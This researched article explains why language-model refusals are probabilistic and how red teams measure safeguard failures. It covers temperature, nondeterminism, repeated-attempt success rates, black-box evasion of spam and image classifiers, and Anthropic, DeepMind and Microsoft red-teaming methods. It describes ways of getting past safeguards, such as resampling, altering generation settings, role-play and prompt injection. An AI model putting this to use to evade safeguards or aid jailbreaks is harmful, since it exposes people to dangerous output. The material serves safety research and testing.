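# Probing language models for the point where their safeguards fail: randomness, repeated attempts and red teaming

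## Why a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that read a text and continue it one small piece at a time. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and usually add other programs that check the model's input and output. Whether these protections block a request is a matter of probability. A model that refuses a request today may answer the identical request tomorrow, even if nothing has changed, and a small change of wording can make an answer more or less likely. Repeated attempts can therefore produce answers that a single attempt almost never would.

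Because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, one refusal is weak evidence that the model is safe. To learn what a model will do, developers and outside researchers have to repeat the request many times and count how often the model refuses. Much of the research concerns how to count properly and how far to trust the totals.

### How a model draws its words

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. It usually picks a likely token but occasionally picks an unlikely one. Because each step depends on the text so far,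 a single unlikely token can change the rest of the answer.

In a much simplified case, a model given a harmful request assigns a probability of 99% to a token that opens an apology and 1% to a token that opens an answer. In one run out of a hundred, the text starts as an answer. The most likely continuation is then often more of the answer, though the model can still turn back and refuse a few sentences later.

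Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters each of these choices. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of the token is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand as they are. A lower temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher one narrows them. In the case above, the odds against the answer are 99 to 1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 99 squared to 1, so that the answer begins about once in 9,800 runs, and at T = 2 they fall to about 10 to 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and by convention the software simply takes the token with the highest score every time. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

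Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, its developer interface has rejected any setting other than the default since Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally do not let users set the temperature either, according to a user-compiled table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. Outsiders who test these models therefore have to accept the randomness the provider has chosen.

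### What remains at temperature zero

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which should in theory remove chance. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent a large Qwen model one harmless prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

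The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Customers can't see or control how busy the server is, so the tiny differences look random to them. When Horace He replaced the routines responsible with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to do work that took the standard software 26.

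Commercial services show the effect too. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked two Claude models 20 harmless questions ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched in only 58.5%. An exact match is a strict test, since one changed comma breaks it, and most such differences would not turn a refusal into an answer.

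Rounding differences this small can only change a choice that was already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on different processors and batch sizes, and concluded that models whose probabilities lie near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to these differences. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to the few items where two options are nearly tied. If refusals behave the same way, rounding differences might reverse a borderline refusal but should not reverse a firm refusal of an obviously dangerous request.

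### Chance between runs, unevenness between wordings

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals flip when the request stays the same. He sent 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (the starting numbers for the software's random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across the 20 runs, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The share was 5% to 12% when the temperature was fixed at zero and 13% to 24% when it was fixed at 1. Some of the flips at temperature zero came from the labelling. For one model, Larsen traced at least 9 of 81 flips to the labeller alone.

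Some kinds of request flipped much more often than others. Requests with blunt words such as "bomb" were somewhat more stable than the rest. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable, but 89% of the requests to reproduce copyrighted text were. Larsen attributes the difference to training that gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the copyright cases ambiguous. More randomness did not always produce more harmful answers. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1, perhaps because the models wrote less coherently at that setting.

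Besides varying between attempts at the same prompt, a model may respond differently to two prompts that mean the same thing. Developers teach refusal largely by example. People or other models judge which responses to a set of requests are better, and training pushes the model towards the better ones. The set may be very large, but it can't include every way of phrasing a request. The model has to generalise to wordings unlike any in the set, and nothing guarantees that it will do so in the same way for two sentences that a human reader would consider equivalent. Larsen makes the related point that training on human preferences may not explicitly encourage consistent behaviour at all.

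*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a rough comparison of the effects of randomness and wording, though for ordinary text and not for refusals. With exact repeats at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. When the experimenters altered the inputs, the shares rose to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7 almost every run gave a new text whether or not the input had been altered, so on this measure temperature mattered more than wording. But a harmless synonym and a reversed decision both count as a distinct text, so we can't tell from these figures which effect is more likely to break a refusal.

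Repeating a prompt gives the same odds of a harmful answer each time, whereas rewording it may change those odds considerably. A provider could remove the randomness by using greedy decoding and He's slower routines, but the unevenness between wordings would remain. Each wording would then always produce the same outcome, and some would produce a harmful answer for anyone who used them.

Researchers use the term "refusal boundary" for the region of inputs where a model gradually shifts from mostly refusing to mostly complying. Within this region, a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers the same prompt, as happened with many of Larsen's copyright requests.

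### Safeguards and the people who test them

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Refusal training is a safeguard inside the model. The provider may add a filter that checks each request before it reaches the model, and another that checks each response before it reaches the user. These filters are often classifiers, smaller models that sort text into allowed and forbidden. The provider may also monitor accounts, and limit or close the account of anyone who keeps asking for forbidden things. Anthropic, for instance, ships Claude Opus 5 with separate cybersecurity classifiers, and developers can have the blocked requests sent to an older model. As Monteuuis and colleagues point out, companies rarely publish the design of these safeguards, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell which one stopped a request.

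A harmful answer reaches the user only if it gets past every layer of safeguards. If a model writes a harmful answer in 1% of attempts and the output filter misses one harmful answer in ten, then one gets through in 0.1% of attempts, assuming the two failures are independent. They may well be correlated, because a filter trained on examples similar to the model's may also be less likely to catch a phrasing unusual enough to get past the model's training.

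A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find and measure its failures. The practice comes from information security. In traditional testing, according to Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, the same technique on the same input always gives the same output. Some ordinary bugs depend on timing, but the rule holds well enough for a tester to record a flaw once, report it to the engineers and check later that it has been fixed. With a generative model, the same test prompt may succeed on one try and fail on the next, so Microsoft's red teams run each test several times and have automated much of the work. They test both the model alone and the finished application with its filters, and they repeat the tests when developers change the model's standing instructions, because nobody can predict what the change will do.

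A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks work on only one request. Developers worry much more about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. An attempt consists of one input, one response and one verdict on that response. The verdict comes from a judge, which can be a person, a list of tell-tale phrases, a classifier or another language model. The judge can be wrong. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses earlier responses to choose each new input.

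The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds. If a method works on 5 of 50 requests, its ASR is 10%. Many studies allow several attempts per request and count the request as a success if any attempt succeeds. With N attempts, this is written ASR@N. Because ASR@N is a share of requests, not responses, an ASR@100 of 50% on 50 requests could mean as few as 25 harmful answers out of 5,000.

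### One success in K attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt on a given request gets a harmful answer. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that K of them all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself K times, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is about 60% over 90 attempts and about 98% over 400, even though each attempt still has only a 1% chance. Over 100 attempts it is 63% rather than 100%, because some runs contain two or three successes and others none. The attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts. If a developer cuts p to 0.001, even odds take about 693 attempts.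 For small p, the required number of attempts is proportional to 1/p, so a safeguard that lowers p makes an attacker need more attempts but does not prevent eventual success.

The formula applies to someone who needs to succeed only once. If a jailbreak has to work on all K attempts, the probability of success is p^K, which shrinks as K grows. A prompt that works half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of working ten times in a row.

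The formula assumes that p is the same at every attempt and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. Later work tests both assumptions. They are open to doubt because an adaptive attacker changes p along the way, trying to raise it, and a provider who closes suspicious accounts cuts the series short. Nguyen and colleagues add that putting the average p of many requests into the formula won't reliably give the correct average result.

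They also tried repeating requests without a jailbreak. They gave Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. When the model answered each request once, all 50 responses contained a refusal phrase. The experimenters then sampled 100 answers to each request at temperature 0.8, the default of the software they used. According to a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. One experimenter read the answers informally and estimated closer to 42%. Some of the answers were incoherent, nobody had validated the judge for this use, and a small model without filters does not represent a commercial service well. Even so, a test with one answer per request would have found a failure rate of zero. The 50% result is consistent with every request having about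 a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, which would predict harmful answers to 75% of requests after 200 attempts. It is equally consistent with half the requests having a much higher chance and the rest having none, in which case another hundred attempts would produce harmful answers to almost no additional requests.

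## Probing spam filters and image classifiers, 2004 to 2019

People were getting past machine-learned safeguards by trial and error long before chatbots existed. In the early 2000s, they did this to spam filters, which classify email. Many filters used naive Bayes, a method that weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in other mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Spammers responded by misspelling words common in spam and adding words common in legitimate mail.

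*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. Every disguise costs the spammer some sales, so the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the message's spam score below the filter's threshold, and leaves the message alone if those changes would cost more than getting past the filter is worth. Dalvi and colleagues calculated this best response and then built a filter that anticipates it. They assumed that the spammer knows every weight in the filter, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

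A real spammer has to find out by experiment what gets past a filter. John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, tried this on POPFile and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. As Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, he first added random words to a short spam message without learning whether each copy got through, and only 0.04% did. He then put a remote image in each message so that he would know when a copy had arrived, and trained a second filter on the random words in the copies. This feedback made the attack work, and after 10,000 messages to a single user he had a small set of words that could get a spam through. He considered the attack impractical, and an email program can stop it by not loading remote images.

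### An attacker who sees only accept or reject

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) turned this kind of experiment into a mathematical problem. The attacker can submit any message to the filter and learns only whether the filter accepts or rejects it. The attacker starts with one accepted message, one rejected message and a cost function, which scores every possible message by how far it departs from the one the attacker would ideally send. In the simplest version, each word added or disguised adds one to the score. The aim is to find an accepted message with the lowest score, or close to it, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

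Lowd and Meek asked for which filters an attacker can always do this with a number of queries that grows only polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the number of features (the message properties the filter measures). They found that this is largely possible for linear filters, which include naive Bayes.

A toy filter shows why. Suppose it measures two things, the percentage of letters that are capitals and the percentage of words that are links, and computes

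score = 0.1 × capitals + 0.2 × links

For example, a spam filter might reject any message that scores above 5.3. The attacker doesn't know the filter's weights or threshold, only that a message with 10% links passes with no capitals and fails with 80% capitals. The verdict must change somewhere between 0% and 80% capitals, so the attacker tests 40%, keeps the half of the range whose ends still get different verdicts, and repeats.

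| Test | Capitals | Score (hidden from the attacker) | Verdict | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.0 | reject | 0 to 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.0 | accept | 20 to 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 5.0 | accept | 30 to 40% |
| 4 | 35% | 5.5 | reject | 30 to 35% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 5.25 | accept | 32.5 to 35% |
| 6 | 33.75% | 5.375 | reject | 32.5 to 33.75% |

The true limit for this message is 33%. Each test halves the range in which the limit could lie, so six tests have narrowed it from 80 percentage points to 1.25, and four more would narrow it to less than 0.1.

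The attacker can now repeat the search with 20% links. The limit on capitals drops to 13%, so ten extra percentage points of links count as much as twenty of capitals. In a linear filter this ratio is the same for every message, so the attacker has to measure it only once. A filter with 100 such features would take one short search per feature, perhaps a thousand queries in all. Trying every combination of ten values per feature would take 10^100 queries.

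The spammer then has to weigh these exchange rates against the costs. Suppose removing a point of links costs five times as much in lost sales as removing a point of capitals. Links carry twice the weight, but cutting capitals lowers the score 2.5 times as much for the same cost, so capitals are the better thing to cut. Lowd and Meek showed that when features can take any value and costs add up in this way, the attacker can do no better than to change only the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost.

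Words are harder to probe because a word is either in the message or not, so there is no midpoint to test. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's classification is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Even without knowing which words can change it, an attacker can use a polynomial number of queries to find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, provided every change counts equally.

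Lowd and Meek tested their attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against the other. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. The finished messages typically differed from the original spam by 10 to 34 words, and more than half were within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes. These figures leave out the 16% of runs against naive Bayes, and 28% against the other filter, in which the attacker found no word that changed a verdict. The median of 261,000 queries is about 11 for each word in the dictionary, which is few compared with the number of possible messages but still a lot of queries. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that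 a spammer with some knowledge of email could manage with far fewer.

A companion paper, also from 2005, shows the benefit of feedback more directly. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek counted how many words a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Without access to the filter, 150 or fewer words chosen from public collections of text were enough, and test queries cut the number to 30. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, perhaps because so many spammers were already using them. In preliminary tests, retraining the filter frequently reduced the damage.

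In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the theory from linear filters to every classifier whose accepted or rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Here too, an attacker could evade detection with close to the smallest possible change to the input, without mapping the boundary.

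### Image classifiers and the final label

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural network image classifiers could misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after its pixels are slightly adjusted. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

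Most early methods for finding adversarial images needed access to the network's internals, particularly the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the result. Others needed the probabilities the network assigns to each label. Users of a commercial service may see neither. An attacker can instead collect labels from the target, train a substitute network on them, and attack the substitute in the hope that the same altered image will fool both. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) traces this approach to Papernot and colleagues in 2017.

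Brendel and colleagues attacked the target classifier directly, using only its final label. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier misclassifies, often one that looks nothing like the original. It then moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The path follows the boundary between right and wrong labels. Its final alterations were about as small as those found by methods with full access to the gradient.

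The attack needed many more queries, averaging 1.2 million calls to the model before it converged on ResNet-50, a standard image network. A leading gradient method made 16,000 calls and computed the gradient as many times. A neural network's boundary is curved, so an attacker can't measure an exchange rate once and use it everywhere, as they could with a linear filter. An attacker could stop much earlier by accepting a slightly larger alteration. In one example, after about 10,000 calls, a human viewer would plainly see a cat, but the model still labelled the picture a Dalmatian.

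Attacks that used less information about the model sometimes worked better. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but it did this by making the gradient useless and barely moved the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack doesn't use the gradient, and it fooled distilled networks with alterations about as large as those it needed for undistilled ones. Brendel and colleagues also tried it on two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities. The attack found misclassified versions of the logos and portraits shown in their paper, but these models were harder to fool than the research networks. Most of the alterations were far larger, and some left faintly visible noise.

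### Random errors and nearby errors

Image classifiers also make mistakes when random noise degrades a picture, as in a photograph taken in poor light. One group of researchers studied these mistakes while another, working mostly separately, studied adversarial examples. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both groups were studying the same error set, meaning all the inputs a classifier gets wrong. The error rate under noise is the chance that a random noisy copy of an image falls in this set. An adversarial example is an input in this set that is very close to the clean image.

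The argument is geometric. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Gaussian noise shifts each number by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose that near this picture the boundary is flat and that everything beyond it is an error. Then only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and the size of that part also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies are errors, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

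d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a fraction μ of a standard normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1% this value is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is much further away, because small shifts in thousands of directions add up. Its distance is σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions, which comes to 5.54 here. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies that revealed it. In three dimensions a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the error itself.

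The formula also implies that the distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. The distance is 0.31 at an error rate of one in a thousand and about 0.48 at one in a million. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes networks in practice. For each test picture, they measured the noise level that produced 1% errors and then searched for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the predicted line. For one panda picture, 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so a single flat boundary doesn't describe all the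 errors around a picture.

They also proved a theorem that assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary. For a given error rate under Gaussian noise, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most the formula's value, and a flat boundary achieves that value. The theorem covers only noisy copies, so for clean pictures the argument rests on the measurements.

Those measurements have exceptions. One network trained to resist adversarial examples of handwritten digits resisted small alterations, but under Gaussian noise it was right only 78% of the time, against 97% for an ordinary network. Performance under Gaussian noise also does not predict performance under every kind of degradation. A network trained on adversarial examples of everyday objects did better than an ordinary one under noise and blur, but under the most severe change of contrast its accuracy fell to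 55%, against 85% for the ordinary network. The whole analysis also assumes that the added noise never changes the correct label.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial errors with ordinary test errors on an artificial visual task with almost unlimited training data. Ordinary errors clustered near the line where the correct answer changes, on pictures that people also find difficult, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. This is compatible with Ford's argument, which concerns errors under noise rather than errors on clean test pictures. When Kindermans and Staats trained the network with Gaussian noise, adversarial errors fell by roughly 90%, and most of those that remained were near the true dividing line. A low error rate on clean pictures may therefore be weak evidence about nearby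 failures, and the error rate under noise is a better guide.

### From classifiers to text generators

Someone who sees only whether a chatbot refuses or answers is in much the same position as Lowd and Meek's spammer. They can compare wordings and keep the ones that do better without knowing the model's internals. Like the spammer, they are limited in what they can change, because a reworded request is useless if it no longer asks for the harmful thing. Ford's argument suggests, by analogy, that a failure that turns up once in many random variations may be close to a wording that causes failure more reliably, though his formula can't be used to calculate how close.

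Text is made of separate tokens with no midpoint between them, so neither the halving search nor Gaussian noise applies directly to a prompt. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between two prompts. Counting changed words, as in the spam experiments, places a sentence closer to its negation than to a faithful paraphrase. Lowd and Meek called it an idealization to assume that the attacker has a cost function and can submit any input.

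Random outputs cause a different problem. Each step of the halving search permanently discards half of the range, so one wrong answer discards the half that contains the threshold. If every answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, all six answers in the table above would be right only 53% of the time. The attacker could repeat each question and take the majority answer. That works well where a model nearly always refuses or nearly always complies, but it needs many more repeats close to the refusal boundary. At a 55% refusal rate, it takes about 400 repeats for the difference from an even split to reach twice the standard error. Lowd and Meek left open how their results would hold up against noisy classifiers.

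A spammer succeeds when the message arrives, which can be checked without reading it. When a chatbot doesn't refuse, a judge still has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and the judge's mistakes add to the randomness of the model. Random changes to the wording of a request also make it harder to know the right response. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after noise is added, but a request with a few words altered at random may have become harmless, in which case the model is right to answer it.

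## How red teams changed their methods for generative models, 2022 to 2024

An engineer can test an image classifier with correctly labeled pictures, but to test a chatbot, someone has to think of requests, send them and decide whether each reply is harmful. In 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both did this on a large scale. Anthropic paid people to write the attacks, while DeepMind had a language model write them.

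### Attacks written by people

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to get an AI assistant to produce harmful replies. The workers chose their own subjects and didn't know which of twelve models they were testing. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), with four versions of each. Two of the versions used a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to predict which of two replies people would find less harmful.

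| Version | Safeguard | Resistance to attack, by the scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, only one example conversation to imitate | No trend with size |
| Prompted | 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies | No trend with size, little different from plain |
| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 replies and shows the two with the best scores | No trend with size, the most resistant overall |
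| RLHF | Training towards replies with good scores | Rises with size, equal to rejection sampling at 52 billion |

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which a model learns from people's preferences between replies.

After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues used some of these choices to train the scoring model. They also wanted to take advantage of the models' randomness, since two replies give twice as many chances to catch a harmful one.

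The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. By these ratings, rejection sampling was again the hardest version to attack, but no version became clearly harder to attack as model size increased. Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to get high scores from the same scoring model that produced the results in the table. Those results are therefore not an independent test of the RLHF models, and the trend with size is less certain than it looks.

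The 14 examples had made the models less toxic in earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts, but they made no clear difference against people who could change their approach mid-conversation. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial. If so, a fixed list can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

The human attackers also left gaps. About 50 workers made some 80% of the attacks, and a few reused one template over and over, which let them finish more paid tasks. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, got harmful replies from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, which none of the workers' recorded attacks did. A different group of attackers might have had a success rate far above or below 35%.

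### Attacks written by a model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the whole test. One language model wrote questions, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged answers as offensive. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew a flagged reply. Each question got only one reply, so this figure could reflect a few questions that nearly always draw offensive replies or many that occasionally do.

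Perez and colleagues compared the model's questions with ones that paid attackers had written for an earlier data set. The attackers' questions were offensive 36% of the time, and the model's 2.3% of the time. The automated test therefore found many cases in which an inoffensive question got an offensive answer, which people trying to provoke a chatbot are less likely to find. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the human data set.

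The researchers then rewarded the question-writing model for every offensive reply it obtained. In the most successful run, over 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. Perez and colleagues had included a penalty to preserve variety, and weakening it raised the success rate but made the questions less varied. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) later criticised the method for repeating a few successful patterns. An automated attacker can therefore have a high success rate while finding few of the ways a model fails.

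The classifier also limited what the method could find. When it flags a harmless reply, a person can correct the mistake, but nobody reviews the harmful replies it misses. A hate speech classifier also won't detect misinformation. Perez and colleagues expected outsiders to use the same technique against commercial models, and an outsider needs only one success. But the developer has an advantage because it can run as many tests as its computers allow before release and limit how many requests an outsider may send.

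### Failures hidden by the default settings

DeepMind's chatbot drew each token only from the most likely candidates that together made up 80% of the probability. This kind of cut-off can hide failures. If a model assigns 99% probability to starting an apology and 1% to starting a harmful answer, the apology alone covers the 80%, so the harmful answer never begins and a tester who kept the cut-off would record no failures.

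*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the generation settings alone exposed failures in open-weight models. Commercial providers can stop users from changing these settings, as several now do, but anyone who downloads a model can choose any setting. A test of an open-weight model at its default settings therefore covers only some of the ways people will run it.

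### Why Microsoft rebuilt its tools

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI red team in 2018, before chatbots became popular. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, he describes how the team attacked machine-learning systems, drew up a taxonomy of their failures and published its tools. In 2021 it released Counterfit, a program that automated such attacks. When the team got early access to GPT-4 in 2022, its tools, taxonomy and procedures no longer worked. He writes that "in essence, we had to start all over again", and he told CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that the team's tool "broke".

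Microsoft's brief published explanation is that the underlying principles and the range of possible attacks had changed. Part of the difficulty is that software can automatically detect a wrong label but not a harmful reply. Siva Kumar's team had prepared for criminals and foreign governments. It now also had to consider attacks by teenagers with time to experiment, and careless answers that could harm distressed users without any attack.

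In February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) and named three differences between testing generative AI and earlier red teaming. Testers now look for unfair or invented content as well as security failures. The systems they test vary widely in design. Their results are also more probabilistic, which Microsoft attributes to several layers of a product. The model's output is random, the surrounding software may call different plug-ins from one run to the next, and small differences in a user's wording can change the result. Repeating a test on the model alone would miss the variation that the rest of the product adds.

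A team that tries 20 strategies for each of 10 harms, in text, images and audio, has 600 tests. Running each test 50 times produces 30,000 responses, which would take one person 500 hours to judge at a minute each. Microsoft's tool PyRIT can automate much of this work. It starts from harmful prompts supplied by the tester, uses a language model to generate more, sends them and scores the replies with a classifier or another language model. It can also use the last score to choose its next message. Microsoft says that in one test of a Copilot product, its team generated and scored several thousand prompts in hours rather than weeks. Microsoft gives no error rate for the scoring, so we can't tell how many failures the faster method missed.

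### From pass or fail to a rate

Security testers had the same problem with prompt injection, an attack that hides new instructions in the text an application passes to a model. *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024), a post for the security company NCC Group, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query. A database is deterministic, so a vulnerable application reacts to SQL injection in a way the tester can observe. Selvi shows a prompt injection that fails at first, as though the application were protected, and then succeeds when the tester sends the same text again.

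An injection that works 30% of the time will still fail on every attempt 17% of the time when tried five times. Selvi recommends repeating each test, with and without minor variations, and then checking every apparent success, because models can produce false output. For example, a model asked to reveal its hidden instructions may produce a plausible list unrelated to the real ones, and only someone who has the originals can tell.

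The result of such a test is a rate. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises security testing by outside researchers, told CSO Online that the same attack may work once, 10 times or 90 times in 100 attempts. A pass-or-fail report would record a vulnerability in all three cases, though they call for different responses. Reports also need to give the number of attempts alongside the rate, because the chance of at least one success rises with more attempts.

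*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts that mentioned people, such as a boss and a secretary, without giving their gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Repeating a prompt can reveal a pattern that a single picture of a male boss cannot. Fifty repeats are enough to detect a tendency that affects half the output, but they would miss a failure with a 1% chance per attempt about 60% of the time.

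Automation helped the team test more widely and estimate how likely a failure was, but the team still relied on people for judgements that software makes badly. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider language models less reliable at judging content in specialised fields such as medicine than at spotting hate speech. Ganguli's study had a similar problem with crowdworkers, since those without training in chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a drug would work. Siva Kumar's team now includes experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, and its members speak 17 languages between them. People also decide what to look for, and they find weaknesses that no existing test covers.

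Siva Kumar of Microsoft reports that larger models have been easier to jailbreak, because RLHF makes them better at following instructions, including an attacker's. But Ganguli and colleagues found that larger RLHF models were harder to attack. Both may be right, since Siva Kumar gives a general impression without figures, and his team tested newer models with different attacks. The role-play attacks that Anthropic's staff found fit his explanation, since they also exploited the model's tendency to follow instructions.

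### Exploration without a shared standard

By 2023 governments were using red teaming as a policy tool. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned it eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, but did not specify who should do the testing or how much would be enough. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six published exercises, including one by Anthropic that used crowdworkers and one by DeepMind that used language models. They found no agreement on what a red team should test, how it should work or how to judge its success.

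The differences affected the findings. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Experts had more time and sometimes used versions of a model without its safeguards. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and only Anthropic released its full set of attacks. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming may work well inside companies, but they object to offering it as an answer to every safety concern. They say this verges on "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people.

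They propose a list of questions for every exercise. Before it starts, the team should state which version of the model it will test, which risks it is looking for and what level of risk is acceptable. Afterwards, it should report what it spent, what it found and who will fix the problems. The list asks whether others could reproduce the exercise, but not how many times the team repeated each test. Two teams could follow the list, test the same model for the same risks and still report different results because one tried each prompt once and the other tried it 100 times.

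Bullwinkel and colleagues in effect reply by distinguishing red teaming from safety benchmarking, which runs a fixed set of tests so that people can compare models. A benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team may discover new ones, which can then become part of a benchmark. Standardising red teaming too strictly would defeat its purpose of finding new harms.

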